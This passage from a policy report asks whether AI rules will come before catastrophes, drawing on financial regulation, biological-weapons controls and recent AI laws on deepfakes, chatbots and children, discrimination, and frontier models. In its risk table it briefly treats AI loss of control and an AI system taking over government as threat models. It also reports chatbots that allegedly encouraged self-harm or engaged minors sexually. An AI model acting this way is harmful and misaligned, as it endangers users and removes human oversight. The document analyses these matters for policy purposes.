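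Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was between them too, with about $209 billion in assets when customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, found that the bank's assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. About 80 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw quickly. Regulators closed SVB on a Friday and Signature Bank that Sunday.

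By Sunday the government had also promised to protect every depositor at both banks. The FDIC must usually choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank, but a 1991 law allows an exception when that would endanger the wider economy. Two-thirds of each board, at the FDIC and the Fed, had to recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary had to consult the president before approving it. These steps took roughly two days. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost to the FDIC at $16.7 billion, which the agency set out to recover from 110 other banks.

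It is unclear how much the 2018 law contributed to SVB's failure. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve Board blamed the bank's managers, slow supervisors and the looser rules. The Board also conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved SVB, though they would probably have made it stronger, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Fed's inspector general mostly did not blame the looser rules for weak supervision. The case therefore shows that Congress loosened the rules within a decade, but it is weaker evidence that this caused the failure.

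### Do financial rules fade or stick?

Coffee thinks this pattern repeats, and calls it the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crash, angry voters help politicians overcome the banks' opposition. Then voters lose interest, partly because few understand capital rules, while the banks keep lobbying. Coffee uses Olson's theory to explain why the banks usually win this second stage. They ask for a higher threshold or a wider exemption rather than full repeal, and argue that the change will create jobs.

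His best example is bankers' pay. Dodd-Frank required regulators to curb bonuses that could encourage ruinous risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and drafted new ones in 2016, but had adopted neither by 2018. The banks had blocked this part of the law without getting it repealed. An AI law that leaves its hardest requirements to an agency could fail in the same way, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice.

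Coffee traced the cycle back to 1720, when shares in Britain's South Sea Company crashed and Parliament banned new joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter. The company had supported the ban because it wanted less competition. The ban lasted until the Industrial Revolution, and the main American laws of the 1930s survived largely intact for about 50 years. Congress and regulators began to cut back Dodd-Frank after only a few years. Europe had been slower to act and to retreat, perhaps because no single party can take control of the European Union, though Coffee admitted that Europe's retreat might not have started yet.

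Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the larger problem is that bad laws survive. Legislators have to be seen to act in a crisis, before anyone knows what caused it. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that they therefore turn to proposals campaigners had prepared for other problems. Dodd-Frank was 848 pages long, compared with 31 for the Federal Reserve Act, and required 400 sets of rules. By the law's first anniversary, agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that Congress delegated so much partly so it could blame the agencies if the rules failed.

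Coffee concedes that the trading the Volcker Rule restricted did not cause the 2008 crash, but he still defends the rule because each crash tends to come from an unexpected direction. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) puts more weight on chance events, political entrepreneurs and coalitions than on panic. The Federal Reserve Act also shows that a response to a crisis need not be hasty.

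Coffee and Romano draw opposite conclusions from the same rule. A 2002 law on corporate accounting made companies pay auditors to check their internal controls, which was expensive for small firms. Coffee says regulators and Congress quickly relaxed the requirement. Romano complains that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms.

They therefore propose different remedies. Romano wants financial laws to expire unless legislators review and renew them. Coffee wants a permanent, industry-funded watchdog whose members would choose their own successors and publicly criticise weak rules.

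Romano's remedy is appealing for AI because a rule about today's models may be useless in five years. But expiry is risky for rare catastrophes. If a frontier AI law came up for renewal after five quiet years, legislators could not easily tell whether the law had worked or the danger had never existed, and developers would still be lobbying against it. Requiring a review while the law stays in force would avoid some of that risk, but it would also leave companies subject to bad rules for longer.

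### Emergency powers and permanent supervision

The laws of 1913, 1933–34 and 2010 all followed disasters, which weakens the argument that legislators will regulate catastrophic AI risks early because they regulate banks strictly. But these are famous cases and may not be typical, so it helps to look at a longer list.

Romano (2024) identified 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Ten passed during a financial crisis or within two years of its end, and the other 15 passed at other times. Those crisis periods covered 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed about one important banking law every two years in crisis periods and one every four years otherwise. Romano also estimated the chance that Congress would pass at least one such law in a given year:

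P(law) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × crisis))

Here "crisis" is 1 in a crisis period and 0 in other years. The estimate of b was about 1.35, so a crisis period multiplied the odds of a law by e^1.35, or nearly four.

Congress can therefore pass banking laws without a crisis, and did so most of the time. In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Ohlrogge (2022) similarly found that the idea that crises drive legislation fits securities law much better than banking law. But Romano found that the laws passed in crisis periods contained more regulation and led to more of it afterwards. Laws passed at other times sometimes loosened the rules. So strict statutes, at least, seem to depend heavily on disasters.

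Finance has officials who can act before Congress does. In 1907 the country already had organised banks, visible prices and memories of earlier panics, but no central bank or deposit insurance, so the rescue depended on the judgment of one private banker, J. P. Morgan. In 2023 officials responded to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) within a weekend. Supervisors had also been examining SVB for years before it failed, and they did not need Congress to identify bank failure as a danger first.

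These powers came from earlier disasters too. Congress created the Fed's emergency lending power during the Great Depression and the FDIC exception after the bank failures of the 1980s. Standing authority and a government that pays can explain a quick response to the next crisis, but not why Congress passed the first law.

Emergency powers are also easier to use when companies want the help. Most of the Fed's emergency actions in 2008 provided companies with funding, whereas officials in an AI emergency might have to order a developer to shut down its best product. Bank regulators do have harsher powers, as SVB's closure shows, but they have them because a bank needs a charter to operate, and American AI developers don't need one.

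### Four kinds of catastrophic AI risk

Some catastrophic AI risks resemble a bank panic more closely than others. The ratings below are this report's own, and some are open to dispute.

| Property | Cyberattack on payments or infrastructure | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised firms that stand to lose | Yes | Few | Some | Few |
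| Regulator with standing authority | Yes for banks, uneven elsewhere | For pathogens, less for AI models | Very little | Very little |
| Prices that signal danger | Partly | Hardly | Hardly | Wages, slowly |
| Crisis within living memory | Serious attacks, no catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Government that will pay | Probably | Yes | For limited damage | Partly |

A cyberattack on payments is the closest match. Banks would lose money and customers within hours, and a central bank would probably lend to any bank that could not pay the others. Banks can also learn from past attacks. In 2016, thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's access to an international payment network to request nearly $1 billion in transfers, and stole $81 million. Insurance prices help only a little, because an insurer can raise premiums after a run of attacks but cannot see a new AI model's abilities before its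 release.

Officials have less complete authority over other infrastructure, but they can still act quickly where they have it. In May 2021, a cyberattack by criminals forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. About three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing powers to order pipeline companies to report cyberattacks.

But these powers mostly cover the victims of an attack. A bank supervisor can make a bank repair its software and can examine technology companies that serve banks. It usually can't stop a developer from releasing a model that criminals will use. If financial stability drives AI regulation, binding rules on banks' defences and suppliers will probably come before rules on frontier models.

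Biological weapons match less well. Airlines and hotels lost enormous sums during COVID-19, but preventing pandemics is not their main business, and they have more immediate things to lobby about. Governments paid trillions of dollars in relief, so they have a strong financial reason to prevent another pandemic. They got little help from markets. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds designed to release money to poor countries in a pandemic, but the bonds paid out only after COVID-19 had spread around the world.

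Loss of control has some organised potential victims, because companies that use AI agents could be harmed if those agents misbehaved. AI developers could also lose customers, but they would pay for most of the precautions. No agency is responsible for preventing loss of control, and nobody remembers a catastrophe of this kind. A government might pay for the damage from a limited accident, but could not if the AI system had taken over the government.

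Market prices are especially unhelpful for detecting catastrophic AI risk. An investor who expects a bank to collapse can profit by betting against its shares, but no one can profit from correctly predicting that AI will kill everyone, so prices might not reflect the danger even if investors were perfectly informed. A developer's shares could also rise if a new ability made its model both more dangerous and more valuable.

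Gradual loss of human influence means people hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time, until voters, workers and officials have little practical say. Each step might look reasonable, as when a ministry lets an AI system draft its budget because the drafts are better. There would be no single moment of crisis. Falling wages might give some warning, and governments would lose income tax as workers lost jobs. But if AI companies replaced that revenue, governments would depend on them more and have less reason to object. Many firms would gain at every step, and responsibility would be split among agencies for labour, competition and elections. The diffuse-harm hypothesis fits this risk much better than the market-stability hypothesis.

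### National security as a third model

Neither hypothesis explains the regulation of biological weapons very well. Governments have restricted these weapons for decades, although few organised groups speak for the public on the subject. Officials treat them as a national security issue because an enemy might use them.

When officials see an enemy, intelligence agencies judge the threat, often in secret, and presidents can act without waiting for public demand. Their tools include export controls, secrecy orders, background checks and criminal penalties. Regulation is easier when there is a plausible enemy and something that officials can physically keep from that enemy. It doesn't require market prices or a recent disaster. Companies find it harder to object in public, and some of them want defence contracts.

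This approach can produce early rules. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 countries began signing a treaty that banned them. The United States acted partly because such weapons could give weaker countries a cheap way to threaten a superpower. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

Rules for American laboratories came later. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail under false pretences. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The next year Congress required controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens.

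That looks like a strict rule adopted after a near miss, but the provision was part of an anti-terrorism law that Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and Congress soon extended the controls to laboratories that merely possessed such pathogens. These rules put real burdens on laboratories, even though biological attacks had killed far fewer people than the roughly 100 who died before the 1938 drug law was passed.

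A security approach to AI would probably set strict limits on who can use a model's biological abilities, and might do so quickly. The export control order of June 2026 set such a limit by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The FBI concluded that an American scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, and a government that fears an enemy may build the dangerous technology itself. These problems are especially serious for loss of control, because keeping a model away from foreigners does not help its operators control it.

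### Poor supervision and firms that are too big to fail

Comparing AI with finance can make financial regulators look better than they are. *The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2024) studied ten crises over two thousand years and concluded that people have still not learned how to avoid them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Its supervisors had authority, access and years of experience, but still did not make the bank fix its problems in time. An AI supervisor would start with less experience, and the technology it oversaw would change faster than banking does.

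Fast action can also be a mistake. The Congressional Research Service notes that the failure of two medium-sized banks posed little danger on its own, and that officials with broad powers may intervene too readily. GAO thinks the 2023 rescue probably helped prevent further instability, because withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week, but it could not establish what would have happened without the rescue. The rescue is therefore good evidence that officials will act on a threat to market stability, but weaker evidence that action was necessary.

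A more serious worry is that concern for stability could protect AI companies rather than the public. Some banks are "too big to fail", meaning their collapse would do so much damage that the government feels it has to rescue them. Customers and lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid a reckless bank, a problem economists call moral hazard.

AI developers could reach a similar position if banks, hospitals and government offices came to depend on a few models. Suppose officials find a flaw that gives a model a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer could fix it by taking the model offline for a day. The shutdown would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. If it cost the model's customers $2 billion, officials who compared only those two figures would leave the model running. If the customers had backup systems and lost only $200 million, the same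 officials would shut it down.

Since 2010, regulators have required the largest American banks to plan for their own orderly failure. A similar duty for AI could require important customers to keep a second supplier or a way to work without the model. Developers would probably resist this less than a limit on what they can build, although the leading developer would have reason to dislike it because customers could leave more easily.

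R Street's worry that expensive rules favour large companies applies to supervision too. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying in 2015 that regulation could act as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business. If AI rules drove out smaller developers, customers would have fewer alternatives, and officials would find it even harder to switch off the models that remained.

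## AI laws that protect identifiable people

The table lists the main binding rules on four harms to individuals as of 5 December 2026. It sorts them by the five grades, from light disclosure duties to outright prohibition.

| Harm | Rule | Enacted | In force | Grade | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | US states, starting with Virginia | From March 2019 | From July 2019 | Prohibition | San Francisco sued 16 "nudify" sites in 2024 |
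| | US, Take It Down Act | May 2025 | May 2025 for individuals, May 2026 for platforms | Prohibition, conduct | 12 warning letters, domain seizures |
| | EU, ban on "nudify" systems | July 2026 | December 2026 | Prohibition | Too recent |
| | China, rules on synthetic media | November 2022 | January 2023 | Conduct | Campaign against AI misuse in 2025 |
| | South Korea, sexual crimes law | March 2020 | June 2020 | Prohibition | 682 suspects in 2024 |
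| | UK, Online Safety Act | October 2023 | January 2024 | Prohibition | Case against X opened in January 2026 |
| Chatbots and children | California, SB 243 | October 2025 | January 2026 | Conduct | Injured users can sue |
| | New York, S9051B | October 2026 | January 2027 | Prohibition of some features | Not yet in force |
| | EU, ban on exploiting people's age | June 2024 | February 2025 | Prohibition | No prominent case |
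| | China, generative AI measures | July 2023 | August 2023 | Conduct | Little public record |
| | UK, Online Safety Act, for some chatbots | October 2023 | July 2025 | Conduct | £50,000 fine for a "nudify" site without age checks |
| Election deepfakes | US states, starting with Texas | From June 2019 | From September 2019 | Prohibition or disclosure | Courts blocked two states' laws |
| | US, ruling on AI voices in automated calls | February 2024 | February 2024 | Prohibition without consent | $6 million fine |
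| | EU, labels on deepfakes | June 2024 | August 2026 | Disclosure | Too recent |
| | China, labelling rules | March 2025 | September 2025 | Disclosure | Penalties for unlabelled accounts |
| | South Korea, election law | December 2023 | January 2024 | Prohibition | 129 suspected cases in three weeks |
| Algorithmic discrimination | New York City, hiring tools | December 2021 | January 2023 | Conduct | Weak, according to a state audit |
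| | Illinois, employment | August 2024 | January 2026 | Conduct | Workers can complain to the state |
| | Colorado | May 2024, replaced May 2026 | January 2027 | Conduct, now mainly disclosure | Not yet in force |
| | EU, high-risk systems | June 2024 | December 2027 | Conduct | Not yet in force |
| | China, recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | Conduct | Inspections from late 2024 |
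| | South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | Conduct | No fines for at least a year |

Most early bans on sexual deepfakes apply to the person who makes or posts a picture and require nothing of AI developers, which helps explain why they passed so early. Federal law did not require American platforms to remove such pictures until almost seven years after Virginia's ban took effect.

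China has no competitive national elections, and its labelling rules cover all synthetic media. Services must put a visible label on AI-made text, pictures, sound and video, and a hidden label in the file. Britain has no AI-specific statute on election deepfakes or algorithmic discrimination, though its older laws against discrimination and false statements about candidates still apply.

### The Take It Down Act

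In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old classmate, and posted them on Snapchat. They stayed online for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

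Berry told her story in public, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok supported it too. The companies already banned such images, so the law mostly required them to enforce their own policies faster.

Publishing a real or AI-made intimate image without consent became a federal crime immediately, while platforms got a year to prepare for the 48-hour removal duty. That duty applies to most sites and apps that host users' posts. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), platforms must also remove duplicates of the image, and they face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

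The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, both objected to the removal duty. A platform can face a penalty for leaving an unlawful image online but not for deleting a lawful one in good faith. Suppose a politician reports an embarrassing news photograph as an intimate image. A moderator with two days and thousands of other requests will probably delete it, and the act gives the photographer no formal appeal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself. The people who might lose lawful posts are a scattered group, though, and no large company took their side.

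The FTC sent its May 2026 warning letters to companies behind "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, the day after the removal duty took effect. These companies had apparently given victims no way to request removal. The agency had already sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, published by NCOSE, which lobbied for the act, reports the first seizures of web domains under it. These are easy targets, and a penalty against a large platform would better test whether the law can be enforced against companies with the legal resources to fight it.

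Companies have fought harder against rules on the AI tools themselves. In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for such tools but thinks the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. The Decoder reported that documents leaked from Meta showed its chatbots could have romantic or sexual conversations with minors. Garcia and Raine's father testified in the Senate in September 2025.

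California state senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Companies must tell users that they are talking to software and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Children get a reminder every three hours, and people can sue if a violation injures them, according to TechInformed. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol* (2025) adds that companies must report to the state each year, and that some duties start as late as July 2027. New York had already required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, in a law signed in May 2025, although press reports called California's law the first of its kind in any state.

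Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at the same time. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, for example by encouraging self-harm. Child advocates thought it protected children better, according to Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025). Newsom worried that it could amount to a complete ban for minors. The bill he signed was much easier for companies to accept. Public sympathy cannot explain why only that bill became law, because both bills responded to the same deaths.

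Over the next year the laws spread and got stricter. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws with much the same structure (Eichen and Leong, 2026). They included conservative states such as Idaho and Nebraska, although Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

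In September California passed another law, named after Adam Raine. It includes time limits for minors, compulsory safety plans and a duty to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies could be liable if they fail to act. A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother holding a picture of him at the event for the new laws.

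OpenAI, which the Raines were suing, supported this law. It may have sincerely agreed with the law, but it also had practical reasons to compromise. In January 2026 it had merged its own ballot measure on children and AI with a rival measure from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group founded long before chatbots became an issue. Voters can pass a law directly through a ballot measure, so OpenAI risked a stricter rule that it had no part in writing.

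New York went further on 28 October. Its new law bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the law's definition is not limited to products marketed as companions, so it probably covers general-purpose chatbots too. Governor Kathy Hochul said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*).

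Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. It left out a duty of care, a general obligation to protect young users from harm, which senators considered essential (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, including rules on chatbots. Several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

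States are arguably moving too fast. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to "protect the children", and that many of the nearly 100 state bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The lawsuits describe terrible cases, but they can't show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. Chatbots might also help teenagers who would not talk to an adult, but those teenagers won't be publicly identified the way victims are.

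Officials who already had the authority to act did so before any of these laws, without needing a legislature to pass a new statute after a child's death. In February 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' personal data, partly because the chatbot had no effective age checks. The regulator later fined the developer €5 million. In July 2023 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued rules that told companies to prevent children from becoming addicted to generative AI.

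### Election deepfakes and the courts

In 2019, Texas banned deceptive videos of candidates close to an election. Curl and Rozenshtein report that more than half of US states now ban deceptive AI-made campaign media or require a label. Legislators have a personal interest in these laws, but federal courts have blocked the ones in Hawaii and California because they could also deter parody and satire, which the US Constitution protects.

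One regulator applied an existing law to AI impersonation. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call in which a fake voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-made voices. It then fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges over the same calls.

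The ruling was easier to defend than a general ban on political deepfakes, because it regulated how messages reached people and didn't require anyone to decide which were deceptive. A fake video on a social network would have been outside the commission's authority.

### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of AI to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. They had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact. A hospital or landlord could therefore face new duties even if it bought its software from someone else.

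Businesses objected from the start to the breadth, cost and uncertain meaning of Colorado's AI law, according to Byte Back (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed "reservations", and legislators failed to amend it in 2025 (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). At a special session that August, a compromise collapsed because developers and their business customers disagreed about who should be liable if the software discriminated. Legislators instead postponed the law, which suited both groups.

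In April 2026 xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. Meanwhile, a bipartisan committee recommended a replacement, which the legislature passed in May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the duties the new law dropped. When software "materially influences" an important decision, the new law still requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers some rights (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the original law, also sponsored the replacement.

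The businesses' objections also had merit. A company that must take "reasonable care" needs to know which kind of fairness the state wants, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which contradict each other. Suppose 60 percent of the applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 percent in another. A bank that approves exactly those who would repay treats equally reliable individuals alike but approves the groups at different rates. If it equalises the rates, it must reject some reliable applicants in the first group or accept some unreliable ones in the second. A company that stops using software has to rely on people, who are also biased.

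Victims of biased software have a harder time campaigning than victims of deepfakes, because most never find out what happened. A rejected job applicant usually sees only a rejection email. In a rare exception, an applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only with the more recent one. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 under a 1967 discrimination law. Because ordinary discrimination law already applied to AI, people still had some protection after Colorado's retreat, though less than legislators had promised.

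### The European Union's two deadlines

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applied in stages. Its prohibitions, which started in February 2025, cover practices such as social scoring, which rates people on their general behaviour, and most software that reads the emotions of workers or pupils. Few large companies depended on selling such products. The duties on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, lending and education, would have imposed costs on far more businesses. Companies must test and document these systems and have people oversee them. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

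In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission proposed a delay, and the final version, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

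The same regulation banned nudification systems and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators added this ban, which was not in the Commission's original proposal, after Grok users made sexualised pictures of real women and children around the start of 2026. It took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was signed. European legislators therefore sped up protection for victims of fake nudes in the same text that delayed by 16 months the protection for people whom hiring software treats unfairly.

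The official reason for the delay is that late technical standards made compliance more expensive than expected (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). That is a fair reason, since it is hard for companies to comply without standards, but the nudification ban had no finished technical standard either. The ban covers any system for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and it lets companies choose among measures such as filters and training the model to refuse. Legislators accepted some vagueness in a rule about sexual images that they found too burdensome in rules about hiring.

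Unlike most earlier laws on sexual deepfakes, the ban also imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose image models. Minnesota's ban led to a free-speech lawsuit. The EU's ban is narrower, because it excludes cartoons and lets developers build the underlying capability as long as they control its misuse.

### What the executive order of December 2025 spared

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. It singled out Colorado's law, on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

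The order also directed two presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws, but told them not to propose displacing those on child safety. This exception is good evidence that child safety rules are politically safe, because it comes from people who wanted fewer state rules. They had also seen the Senate vote 99 to 1 earlier in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, after critics warned that the moratorium would block laws to protect children.

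The exemption for child-safety laws applied only to the proposal for Congress, and the order did not forbid the task force from suing over such a law. The order also exempted state rules on data centres and on the government's own use of AI, so a law could be spared for reasons other than sympathetic victims. It had no similar exemption for rules on discrimination or catastrophic risk.

### Why copyright owners sued and workers got little

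Copyright owners have the money and organisation to lobby, but in the United States they mostly went to court. They could already sue under existing law. A US court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone deliberately copies without permission, so a publisher with 1,000 registered books could ask for up to $150 million. It would keep any award but share the benefits of a new law with every other publisher. Asking Congress to rewrite copyright law would also be risky, because AI developers could lobby for an exception. Some owners used their strong position to sell licences. In 2024 News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism, in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

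In Britain, copyright owners asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the works they had trained on. The House of Lords repeatedly supported this requirement during 2025, but the government passed its data bill without it. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training material. The EU's postponed rules on hiring software will start 28 months after these requirements did.

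Job loss has led to even less binding law. Curl and Rozenshtein think broad legislation is unlikely soon, because nobody can predict what AI will be able to do and many states have only recently set up groups to study the question. These groups may not push hard for legislation. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that reports from 18 state AI committees stressed AI's benefits more than its risks, which the reports usually discussed briefly and vaguely.

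Organised workers have done better, though often without a statute. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on AI in their contract. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that protects musicians' voices from AI imitation. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with the support of the state's social workers. Supporters presented the ban as protection for patients, which it may well be, but it also reserves the work for licensed professionals. The Teamsters, a truck drivers' union, had less success. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human in heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. Office workers outside the licensed professions far outnumber Tennessee's musicians but have no comparable law.

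### How well interest-group theory predicted the order

The dates when laws passed are a poor test of the predicted order, because companion chatbots hardly existed when Virginia passed its deepfake law. The next table therefore shows roughly how long American legislators took to act after each problem became prominent. Those starting dates are judgement calls.

| Harm | Predicted place | Problem became prominent | First American duty of conduct or stricter | Gap |
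|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | 1 | Fake Obama video, April 2018 | Texas, June 2019 | 14 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2 | Press reports, December 2017 | Virginia, March 2019 | 15 months |
| Chatbots and children | 3 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | California, October 2025 | 12 months |
| Algorithmic discrimination | 4 | Press investigation of sentencing software, May 2016 | Colorado, for insurers only, July 2021 | 62 months |

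The theory succeeded most clearly on algorithmic discrimination. It predicted a long fight between organised groups and a final rule weaker than the first draft, and both happened in Colorado. It also correctly predicted that laws against sexual deepfakes would meet little resistance, and that professions would get protection from AI before most workers did. Copyright fits too, since wealthy interests on both sides fought mostly in court and neither won outright in Congress.

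Laws against election deepfakes came early, as the theory predicted, though judges later blocked some of them. The theory's main error was that states moved to protect children sooner than it predicted. The first law came within a year of the first prominent lawsuit, and stricter ones followed a year later. Attention explains this better than lobbying does. The victims were identifiable, their grieving parents could testify, and legislators already had a bill.

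It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the victims and how much to the low cost of the rules, because the two usually occurred together. Cost seems to matter, since the California bill was vetoed even though it concerned the same victims. The tougher laws of 2026 suggest that repeated attention can lead companies to accept more expensive rules. Both factors are discouraging for catastrophic risk, because its worst cases have no past victims and its strictest rules would be expensive.

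## AI laws aimed at catastrophic risk

Legislators considering catastrophic AI risk had no bereaved parents to hear from, but California's legislature still passed a strict bill on it in August 2024, more than a year before the state adopted its first law on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California and New York later adopted laws that require much less of developers, and Congress has passed no law on the subject.

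### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

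Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it would drive research out of California and discourage companies from sharing their models freely. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had already dropped a proposed new agency and narrowed the state's power to sue companies before harm occurs. After these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

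In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of any computing threshold, but it was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

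Newsom also ordered a report from outside experts, which called for transparency and whistleblower protections, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but an official analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standard for managing them. A company with a poor plan can comply if it publishes the plan honestly and follows it.

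| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
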